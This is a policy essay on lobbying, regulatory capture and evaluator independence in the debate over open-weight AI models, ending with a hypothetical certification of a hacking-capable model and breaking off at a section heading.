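Companies and campaigners lobby governments over how to treat open-weight models. Some want developers to publish capable models quickly, and others want those models tested, delayed or blocked. Both sides have good arguments, and both include people who would profit if their side won.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how groups with moral and commercial motives can support the same law. Parts of the US banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a public reason to support the ban, and the bootleggers could quietly share their profits with the same politicians.

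The bootleggers' profits don't show that the Baptists were wrong about drink. But the two groups would disagree about enforcement, since a sincere Baptist would also want the police to stop illegal sales. Similarly, people who fear the misuse of AI should want a certifier to be strict about danger but otherwise as cheap and quick as possible. A company that wants to hold back a free rival benefits from the expense and the delay.

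Also in 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained that a company might welcome a rule that costs it money because the rule may cost its rivals more. If certifying a model cost $10 million, a closed developer with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on certification, while an open-weight developer with sales of $20 million would spend half. If the small developer gave up, and its free model had been reducing the large one's profit by $100 million a year, the large developer would be $90 million better off in the first year.

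### The case for publishing weights, and who profits

Researchers can study a published model for as long as they like without asking its developer, but they need the developer's invitation to study a closed model and may get only a few days.

Open models may also help defenders. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. But he mostly uses this to argue for wide access to closed models, which a developer can monitor. He supports publishing stronger American weights mainly because he thinks companies will otherwise let models under the Chinese government's indirect control run commands on their servers. He accepts that publication would give attackers more ability "in the shadows", but considers Chinese control the greater danger. A certifier would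 have to estimate both dangers to judge whether publication is justified.

One argument for open models is that they help competition, because start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on them without training their own. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, makes this argument in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) and adds that more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face to find, customise and run AI.

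Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, argues for open models on civil liberties grounds. A dissident who plans a protest with a closed model sends those plans to a company, where a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. Closed models also generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people. Gladstein knows such users from two years of helping activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation.

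Most of these benefits don't depend on publishing the most dangerous models immediately. A dissident can plan a protest with a model that is poor at hacking. However, Gladstein says models small enough for a phone can't yet run the AI assistants activists need. An assistant that can write software and operate a computer has some of the skills a hacker wants, so a certifier couldn't always hold back the harmful ability without holding back the useful one.

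Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it profits when more people use those models. If models are free, customers have more money left for computing. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face gives it a further stake in open models. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which suggests that Nvidia expects more from the deal than the platform's current sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips. Even if he keeps that promise, Nvidia would gain from wider use of open models.

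In July 2026 Huang announced an open letter supporting open weights. More than 150 companies signed it, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Microsoft rents out computers that customers use to run models, and IBM sells services to companies that use models. Investors have an interest too, because a start-up that builds on a free model keeps more of its revenue. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, has invested in both Mistral, the French open-weight developer, and OpenAI, so it could gain whichever kind of model succeeds.

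The advocates depend heavily on Nvidia. According to Gladstein, when Huang briefly resigned this year, people in the industry feared that America's support for open weights might fade. If Nvidia's interests changed, the dissident would still need privacy, but officials might hear much less about that need.

### The case for holding weights back, and who profits

Incumbents can cite the dangers of misuse and note that nobody can recall published weights. These dangers are real regardless of who raises them, and some of the evidence comes from AISI, which does not sell models.

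Anthropic is the best-known incumbent in this argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the July letter in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build a model stronger than any American one, which he says would worry him just as much if the model were closed.

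Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, replies that this amounts to a ban on open weights. That is an overstatement if the tests would let harmless models through, but the same tests could still affect open and closed models very differently. A closed model with dangerous knowledge might pass because its developer screens requests and bans abusive users, while an open model with the same knowledge would fail because users can remove its safeguards. The rule would be reasonable, since the open model is riskier, and it would also protect Anthropic's sales.

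In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation but doesn't trust Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to design it, because Anthropic is leading the AI race and preparing to go public. A strong free model could take customers from Anthropic just as investors are deciding what the company is worth.

Incumbents don't all take the same position. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reported on 27 July that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that hadn't signed the letter. Signing demanded little of a company that could keep its own best models closed, but the other laboratories' signatures still don't fit the theory that every closed developer is trying to suppress open models.

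### What the companies spend

US law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The table combines several tallies of these reports. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers January to March. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives Financial Times figures for the first half of the year. Ashley Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* cover July to September.

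| Period in 2026 | Who | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations | $20 million |
| January to June | Google | about $6.5 million |
| January to June | Microsoft | about $5 million |
| January to June | Anthropic | $3.53 million, nearly triple its earlier spending |
| January to June | OpenAI | $2.22 million, nearly double its earlier spending |
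| July to September | Meta | $5.9 million |
| July to September | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | about $7.5 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's combined lobbying spending was 61% higher than in the same months of 2025, which implies that they spent about $4.7 million in the earlier period. Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. But Nvidia has large allies, including Meta, which signed the letter for open weights and spent more in three months than Anthropic did in six.

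These sums cover everything the companies lobbied about, including data centres, chip exports and government contracts. The reports list the subjects but don't divide the money between them, so nobody can work out how much the companies spent on lobbying about open weights.

Elections attract far more money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the November elections. Some went to groups that don't disclose their donors. Much of the rest went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

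Two rival networks of super PACs did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money wasn't used for elections. The networks disagree mainly about how much to regulate AI, and a donor's choice of network doesn't show their position on open weights.

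AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). More than a quarter of it went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The side that wanted regulation therefore spent nearly twice as much in this race, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

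Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost too. The money therefore seems to have achieved little in these races, though it may have influenced people who weren't running in them. Any legislator thinking of sponsoring a certification law now knows it could attract millions of dollars in opposition, and perhaps millions in support.

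### Counting influence in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the industry's influence more broadly. The researchers used academic literature and news reports to list 27 patterns of corporate capture. They found 249 cases of these patterns in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

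The most common patterns were attempts to control the narrative, such as claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or disputed readings of existing law. The first is pressure to loosen rules. This fits what Wei and colleagues heard from policy experts, who worried more about weak regulation than about rules that shut out competitors.

The study doesn't show how often influence worked. On the University of Edinburgh's page about the study, the researchers say they can't draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power. The articles came from four events chosen because AI policy was in the news, and journalists write more about some tactics than others. A company that says regulation stifles innovation may be right about a particular rule. The 27 patterns are probably more useful to a certifier as a checklist than the 249 cases are as a measurement.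 All four events took place before Amodei and other chief executives asked for a slowdown in 2026, so the balance of pressure may have changed.

### An advantage from secret rules

Companies can benefit from a rule they did not lobby for if they learn its contents before their rivals do. The unpublished US framework for testing models before release may be an example. The White House showed it to a selected group of technology companies but generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. More than 25 organisations from the left and right later asked the White House to publish it (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

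A company that has read the framework knows when to give officials its model and what evidence to prepare, and can promise customers a launch date with more confidence. Competitors that haven't read it may prepare the wrong evidence and lose weeks, though nobody has shown that this has happened. The framework reportedly exempts open models, so their developers may lose little for now, but they would start at a disadvantage if the government extended it to them.

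Officials have a good reason to keep test questions secret, but it doesn't apply to deadlines, appeal rights or the kinds of evidence a developer must supply, so a readiness certifier could publish all of these.

### Sacks's charge against Amodei

Amodei (2026) outlined a law for the most advanced AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators working inside developers, and would limit how quickly companies can use AI to build more advanced AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, while companies that make many small custom models can't.

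The reply to Sacks is that small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and change, because few safeguards may remain. A model's danger depends on what it can do, not on the size of its maker. But most custom models have no special ability to cause harm, and a law that applied only above a set level of dangerous capability would not cover them. Sacks's objection is therefore strong only against a broad law.

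There is also evidence that Anthropic accepts some disadvantages itself. Amodei says the company recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. He wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that Anthropic had called for regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. He also proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would affect the leader first and give the others time to catch up, which weakens the objection that a slowdown helps whoever is ahead because rivals would have to slow down too.

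By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the plan can't be capture yet because it hasn't changed any policy, so Sacks is in effect predicting that capture will follow. He made a more specific prediction in October about a draft bill that Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model, and Sacks said that threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

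Rough arithmetic supports him. If one AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training a model to that threshold takes about seven million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, this costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will probably fall. A higher threshold or an exemption for models without dangerous abilities would fix the problem. Whether Anthropic would accept such a change would be better evidence of its motives than the first draft was.

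Whoever writes the first draft of a bill gains influence, because everyone else then argues about its terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought Anthropic's draft was stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, given how many state laws it would override. The draft drew criticism both for regulating start-ups too heavily and for removing existing safeguards.

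### When the charge of capture blocks oversight

A company that wants no oversight can argue that nobody should create an overseer, because any overseer will end up serving the incumbents. Some people call this tactic "reverse regulatory capture". The argument appeals especially to people who distrust large companies, although large companies may be the ones making it.

Sacks may be sincere. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Anyone who thinks the danger is small has good reason to oppose expensive rules, whoever benefits from them. He also said that some ideas in Anthropic's bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Someone who only wanted to block oversight would have little reason to suggest a way to fix the bill.

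He prefers product liability, which lets injured people sue, to an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability would spare start-ups the cost of seeking approval, and it could work quite well for closed models, whose developers keep usage records. It would work much worse for open weights, because attacks are hard to trace to a particular model.

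Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, takes the risk of capture just as seriously but concludes that the government should regulate AI without letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the regulations. A critic whose objection would apply to every possible certifier is arguing against certification altogether, and should have to explain who would stop a dangerous release or why nobody needs to.

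### How to judge an interested argument

A certifier can't ignore everyone with an interest, because few people without one know enough to help. It could start by asking whether an argument holds regardless of who made it. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 largely does, because AISI found similar weaknesses in the safeguards of other open models. A certifier can check Huang's claim that start-ups benefit from open weights by asking start-ups. Amodei's statement that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission is harder to check, because outsiders don't know what the company would otherwise have earned.

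The certifier could also ask whether the speaker would still make the argument if it lost money by doing so. Suppose the certifier thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere. A warning doesn't change that chance if sincere and insincere companies are equally likely to give it. But if 60% of sincere companies would delay a profitable release and only 10% of insincere ones would, seeing a company delay raises the chance to 86%. The delay is evidence only that the company believes its warning, which could still be wrong.

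A test of a speaker's sincerity should ask for a sacrifice that the speaker's own argument recommends. Jake Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asks Amodei to prove his sincerity by supporting a law that would make companies publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. The law would be expensive for Anthropic, but anyone who sincerely thought that published weights were dangerous would refuse to support it, so a refusal would not be evidence about Amodei's motives. It would be fairer to ask whether Anthropic would accept the same tests and delays for its closed models as for open ones, and whether Nvidia would support delaying an open model that AISI found unusually good at hacking.

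Companies should also accept their own arguments when a rival uses them. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected that other public models could do the same things. An open-weight developer could make the same argument about a new release. If Anthropic rejected it, Anthropic would have to explain what was different, and the permanence of publication might be a good enough answer. A company's private lobbying can also be checked against its public statements. In 2022 OpenAI lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's "high risk" category, and in 2023 its chief executive publicly called for regulation.

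Finally, the certifier could ask what evidence would change the speaker's mind. Saxe, for example, wrote in July that attackers had mostly used AI to improve existing methods, and that the crisis had not arrived, though supporters of restriction had implied that it should have by then. A sharp rise in successful attacks using open models would count against his view. A supporter of delay could be just as specific, for instance by naming a speed of patching at which a release would become acceptable. If people on either side can't name such evidence, the certifier should give their forecasts less weight, though any measurements they supply could still be useful.

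A company can also invite a critic to check its work. Anthropic said in October that it was in early discussions with several possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. As a platform for open models, Hugging Face has little reason to flatter a closed developer, and its staff might question assumptions that Anthropic's usual evaluators share. But its interests could lead it to exaggerate faults in Claude, just as Anthropic's could lead Anthropic to exaggerate the danger of GLM-5.3. Nvidia announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so the pending sale of Hugging Face could soon place it under a company that profits from both open models and Anthropic's success. Anthropic would have to decide whether its rule against evaluators holding equity covers an evaluator's owner.

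## Independence rules for AI evaluators, and what they leave uncovered

No American AI law in force restricts an evaluator whose owner holds shares in the developer under review. Evaluators have written a voluntary standard for themselves, Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 whose main duties begin in 2028 and 2029, and the European Union has a code of practice. These rules all cover people who examine models or companies' safety practices. Nobody has written rules for readiness certifiers, but anyone who did would probably start from these.

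### Rules the evaluators wrote for themselves

Transluce's *Governance* dates AEF-1 to 4 December 2025 and describes Transluce as the founder and chair of the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard is voluntary. METR and Transluce have used it, and SecureBio, which tests whether models help people make biological weapons, expands on it in its own principles.

AEF-1 has two main independence requirements. The developer under review must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose any potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation. A checklist turns these into specific questions, for instance about shares and current jobs. Evaluators fill it in themselves, and no regulator checks their answers. For ties other than developer control, AEF-1 relies mostly on disclosure, although Cain's experiments with jars of coins suggest that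 disclosure can make advice worse.

In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter with stricter conditions for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want no AI company at the frontier to own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment to depend on what the evaluator finds. They also ask each company to

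- bring in several evaluators with different expertise,
- let evaluators speak directly to its board,
- limit redactions to a few protected subjects and a set time,
- give evaluators the access of its own senior risk staff, and
- protect them from retaliation, including the loss of their funding after an unflattering report.

The signatories don't say who should provide that funding, and they can't make a company do any of this. Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, but the government employs those inspectors and the plant can't remove them.

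Accenture's work at Anthropic would fail the condition on other business, because Accenture also sells services built on Claude. That condition suits many of the signatories, some of whom run small evaluators, such as FAR.AI and Guidelight, that may compete with large consulting firms for this work. It is still a good rule, as Andersen's consulting for Enron showed.

### Illinois: a yearly audit that the developer arranges

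Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026, after the state's House passed it by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and its group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

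The developer picks the auditor and pays it, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint product business like Anthropic and Accenture's would count. Shares that a competitor holds in the auditor don't seem to count. The auditor's report must list the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it, but the act doesn't require anyone with a conflict to step aside.

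The developer has to publish the report within 30 days. It makes the redactions itself, and the attorney general, who enforces the act, has a right only to a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers.

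These audits would be of limited use to a readiness certifier because the auditor checks whether the developer published a safety framework, followed it and reported on its models. A developer that followed a weak framework would pass.

The act covers open weights, since it defines deploying a model to include letting others copy or modify it. But its thresholds are based on the developer's size and computing, not on what the model can do. By the rough arithmetic used earlier for Anthropic's draft bill, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. A small company that spent less than that to build a model that excelled at hacking would face no audit and could publish the weights without anyone's approval. A large company could publish its model's weights on the same day as its safety report.

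Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates at first, because financial auditors often lack AI expertise and AI researchers often lack audit experience. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) describes this kind of auditing as a profession that doesn't exist yet. A strict reading of "financial interest" would shrink the pool further, so the state may be tempted to read it loosely.

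### California: a voluntary scheme and a compulsory register

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that California was creating its own auditing rules before national and international standards were ready.

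SB 813 lets a state agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organisations". The agency has until 2028 to set the criteria. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations, and those that do may pay a reasonable market rate, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. The organisation should not depend operationally or managerially on the company it assesses. The agency must consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to suspend an organisation. Each organisation must report changes in its funding every year. Working groups that advise on the standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

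Sen. McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, also describes the framework as voluntary. The bill was originally much closer to a certification law. Earlier versions, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the attorney general appoint private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates. Those bodies would have had to follow official conflict-of-interest rules. A certified developer sued over an injury would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. Lawmakers dropped all of these provisions. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but isn't conclusive.

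AB 1405, which has the more detailed rules, bars anyone from selling an audit of compliance with California's AI laws from 2029 unless they join a state register. It doesn't require developers to buy audits. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

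The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars an auditor from

- taking an audit if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence,
- checking anything it materially designed or operated for the same client,
- assigning someone who held a responsible job in the area under audit at the client in the previous 12 months, and
- letting anyone on the audit seek, discuss or accept a job with the client while it lasts.

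An ordinary fee doesn't count as a disqualifying tie. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their own profession's rules. An auditor must describe in its report any material gaps in the evidence it received. This requirement would have been useful in several of the cases of redaction at Anthropic. The state can remove a violator from the register only after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

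An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. Without that clause, an auditor can sign a favourable report and start job talks with the client days later. The studies of patent examiners and credit analysts suggest that this is a real temptation.

Neither scheme has anyone who routinely repeats auditors' work, whereas the PCAOB does this for samples of financial audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary on a White House AI accord, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it could gain from stricter accreditation, but the question is a good one. AB 1405 tells auditors to follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, but there are mostly none for hacking models. Even the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for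 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, doesn't cover the testing of safeguards or AI agents.

### Europe: a voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, binds only the developers who sign it. It is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which imposes duties on every developer whose model, open-weight or not, poses a "systemic risk". Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test such models. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already on the market that has been through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

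Developers normally pick the evaluator, so it matters a great deal who counts as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results of a workshop on this question. The code's expectations about access are also fairly general, so Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels of access.

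Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine developers, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Of these three places, only Europe lets a public authority take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Draft rules would entitle the Commission to see model weights, the systems that host them and anything the developer's employees can see. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, welcomed this because tests that only send requests to a model can miss some dangers. For open weights, the Commission would have to use these powers before publication, but the code doesn't require developers to wait for its approval before release.

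### The evaluator with a sister at the company

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing him to AEF-1. In his reply, published on 3 December 2026, he complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while medical journals use policies of about one page, and that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest outside AI.

Bak-Coleman makes his case with an invented family. Andy and his sister Ann found an AI company, and their father Richard invests in it. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves and sets up an evaluator, which Richard's charity funds. While Andy is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares to match those he gave up. Andy also worries that a harsh report would lose him the job and any further evaluations. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question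 in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

Bak-Coleman seems to be right about the checklist, but AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. Andy would break the standard if he kept quiet about his sister, his father or the job offer. The more serious weakness is that Andy could disclose everything, carry on with the evaluation and apparently still comply. Bak-Coleman mostly asks for more disclosure, but recusal is the better rule for someone in Andy's position.

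The individual gaps he alleges are not equally convincing.

The checklist question about employment covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. It doesn't cover a job that ended last month, a recent consulting contract or a job that starts next month. METR answered "no" to it for the assessment in which a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, but still disclosed the talks because it took the general duty seriously. A less careful evaluator could cite its "no" answer and leave such talks undisclosed, so the Forum should add questions about work in the past few years and about job talks.

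AEF-1's most important gap for open-weight models is that it rules out control of the evaluator by the developer under review, but not by a rival. A closed developer could control the evaluator of an open-weight model as long as the evaluator disclosed the developer's shares. Bak-Coleman gives the real example of Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and if it still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small stake may well be harmless. The Forum's letter is stricter than AEF-1 because it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company.

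Among family interests, AEF-1 specifically addresses shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. A sister is not on that list, so her shares fall under the general duty. A longer list would help, but no list will cover every close friend.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to influence an evaluator. No voluntary standard could, because only a law can give an evaluator a right to return. His last objection is that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The general duty arguably covers a stake that the evaluator knows about, but an evaluator may not know what its donors own. It could make disclosure a condition of accepting their money.

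The state laws treat Andy differently. In Illinois he might well pass, since neither his organisation nor the company owns any part of the other, and the report would just list his family ties. In California the job talks alone would disqualify him, and his ties to Ann and Richard probably would too. But the rule on job talks wouldn't apply if Ann waited to make her offer until he had signed the report.

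| Source of bias | AEF-1 and the Forum's letter | Illinois | California | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by developers | No control by the developer; the letter also opposes other major business and pay tied to findings | Developer hires and pays; no pay tied to results; no financial interest in each other | Client may pay a normal fee, not tied to results | Developer usually picks; the Commission can appoint its own experts |
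| Developers' evidence | The letter asks for a senior employee's access | Auditor sees what it reasonably needs; developer redacts the report | Auditor must report gaps in the evidence | General duty to give access; the Commission can demand more |
| Staff who move | Disclosure | Disclosure | 12-month limit on auditing a former employer; no job talks during an audit; no limit afterwards | General requirement of independence |
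| Governments that favour their own companies | No rule | No rule | No rule | Enforcement by the Commission, which also promotes European AI |
| Pressure from open-model advocates and incumbents | Disclosure of rivals' shares; the letter opposes ownership by any frontier company | No rule | General bar on ties may cover rivals' shares; AI companies help shape standards | Industry took part in drafting the code |

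The rules are most detailed on money and employment, where clear prohibitions are possible. They contain very little about governments, perhaps because governments wrote most of them.

### A hypothetical release

Suppose a company called Marram wants to publish the weights of a model with strong hacking ability, in a country with a certification law. The law sets several tests of readiness, including that at least 85% of hospitals install critical software updates within 30 days. A real law would also need tests for power companies, water suppliers and much else, but this example uses only the hospital test. All the figures are invented.

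Six certifiers hold licences. Marram would like to use the one that approved its last model, but a public office draws the certifier by lot, as in Gujarat's pollution audits. Before the draw, the office excludes a certifier that recently hired one of Marram's engineers and another that is partly owned by a closed developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, and such a body could run the draw.

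That leaves four evaluators, only two of which know much about hacking. A random draw among all four would have an even chance of picking one that lacks this expertise. Drawing only from the two strong ones would avoid that, but Marram could then try to influence both in advance. The office therefore draws from all four and requires the chosen evaluator to borrow specialists from the others, which takes two weeks to arrange.

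Marram pays the certifier nothing. The certifier's money comes from a levy on all developers and a minimum contribution from taxes, which the law fixes for five years so that no contributor can threaten to leave. Koivula and Tlaie draw on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies because they want trusted institutions to exist before the first disaster. These bodies grew out of associations that German factory owners formed in the nineteenth century to inspect steam boilers. But a good reputation isn't enough. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of the French company PIP for years while PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP paid for the inspections, knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence.

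A flat payment from the levy removes the reward for saying yes but encourages evaluators to rush. If a team costs $120,000 a week, finishing five weeks early saves its employer $600,000. Hourly pay would reward delay instead. The office therefore pays for a fixed programme of tests and keeps a reserve for extra ones. This requires administrators who understand the tests, and they are scarce. A public body may also be slow to raise its rates when AI companies start paying specialists more.

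Two teams now work for eight weeks. The capability team trains away the model's refusals and tests it against simulated networks with active defenders. Meanwhile, a few vetted security companies use the model on Marram's servers to look for flaws. The defence team receives a description of what the model can do that omits Marram's name, and studies whether society could cope. Withholding the name makes it hard for the team to favour a national champion or punish a rival's product.

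The split has drawbacks. In a field this small, the defence team may guess the name within a day. The description would be useful to attackers, and more people now have it. Because neither team has all the information, the defence team could spend weeks working on hospital computers when the model is better at attacking the pumps and scanners connected to them. The teams need a few recorded meetings to prevent this, though meeting would make them less separate.

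The defence team checks 200 hospitals at random and finds that 78% meet the 30-day standard, plus or minus about six percentage points. Even the top of that range is below 85%. The true figure may be worse, since badly run hospitals are more likely to refuse a visit. After two weeks of discussion, a panel of five refuses to certify the weights.

Marram can still sell access to the model from its own servers, and does so for three months while the certifier watches what happens. Marram earns some money, and the health ministry, which now knows exactly why the panel refused, helps hospitals update faster. But everyone who needs the weights themselves, such as hospitals that can't send patients' data to Marram, has to wait another three months. Someone could also steal the weights in the meantime.

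In those three months nobody detects a serious attack using the model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if such attacks happened at random once a month on average, there would still be a 5% chance of three months without one. Careful attackers may also be waiting for the weights. So the panel relies more on a second check of 200 hospitals, which finds that 88% now meet the standard, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

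Three members vote to certify and two vote against. The dissenters argue that the true figure could be as low as 83.5%, and the certifier publishes their reasons with the verdict. Outsiders can see that the members disagree about the size of a sample, which they couldn't learn from a certificate that looked unanimous. They can also check later whether these members tend to be right. But publishing a dissent can expose weaknesses. The dissenters' full opinion names the devices that hospitals update most slowly, so the certifier publishes the statistical argument immediately and withholds the list until hospitals have fixed the devices. Some members may also keep quiet to protect their chances of a job with a developer, and a company denied certification by three votes to two will surely quote the two members who voted for it.

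Before Marram can publish, a separate review body examines the file. It can hold up a certificate and reopen the certifier's methods at the request of anyone with relevant evidence. A developer that was refused a certificate can use it too. The review body agrees with the dissenters that 200 hospitals were too few and orders a check of 800. The result is again 88%, but the margin of error is now about 2.2 points, so even the bottom of the range is above 85%. Marram publishes the weights. The review body also raises the minimum sample for later cases, which an inspector limited to checking whether the certifier had followed its own method could not do.

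The review adds four weeks and gives another group access to Marram's secrets and the hospitals' weaknesses. It also creates one more institution that somebody could capture. Its members would need fixed terms and an appointment process that no single minister controls, and an American court may strike down even those protections.

The whole process takes about 31 weeks. At Commey's baseline rate, sophisticated attackers would have a 43% chance of obtaining a comparable model some other way in that time. Removing only the review would lower the chance to 39%. Removing only the three months of hosted access would lower it to 28%, but hospitals caught up during those months. Staged release is the slowest safeguard and probably the most useful. The draw and the published dissent take comparatively little time, so there is a good case for them even if a government thinks seven months is too long.

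Lobbyists would respond to a law like this by trying to change the 85% figure. A closed developer could argue for 95%, and a chip maker for 70%. Officials who wanted Marram to win could also press for a lower figure. At least they would all have to argue about it in public, before anyone knew which model it would apply to. The law also couldn't stop a developer in another country from publishing a similar model in week ten.

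### Who has to prove what

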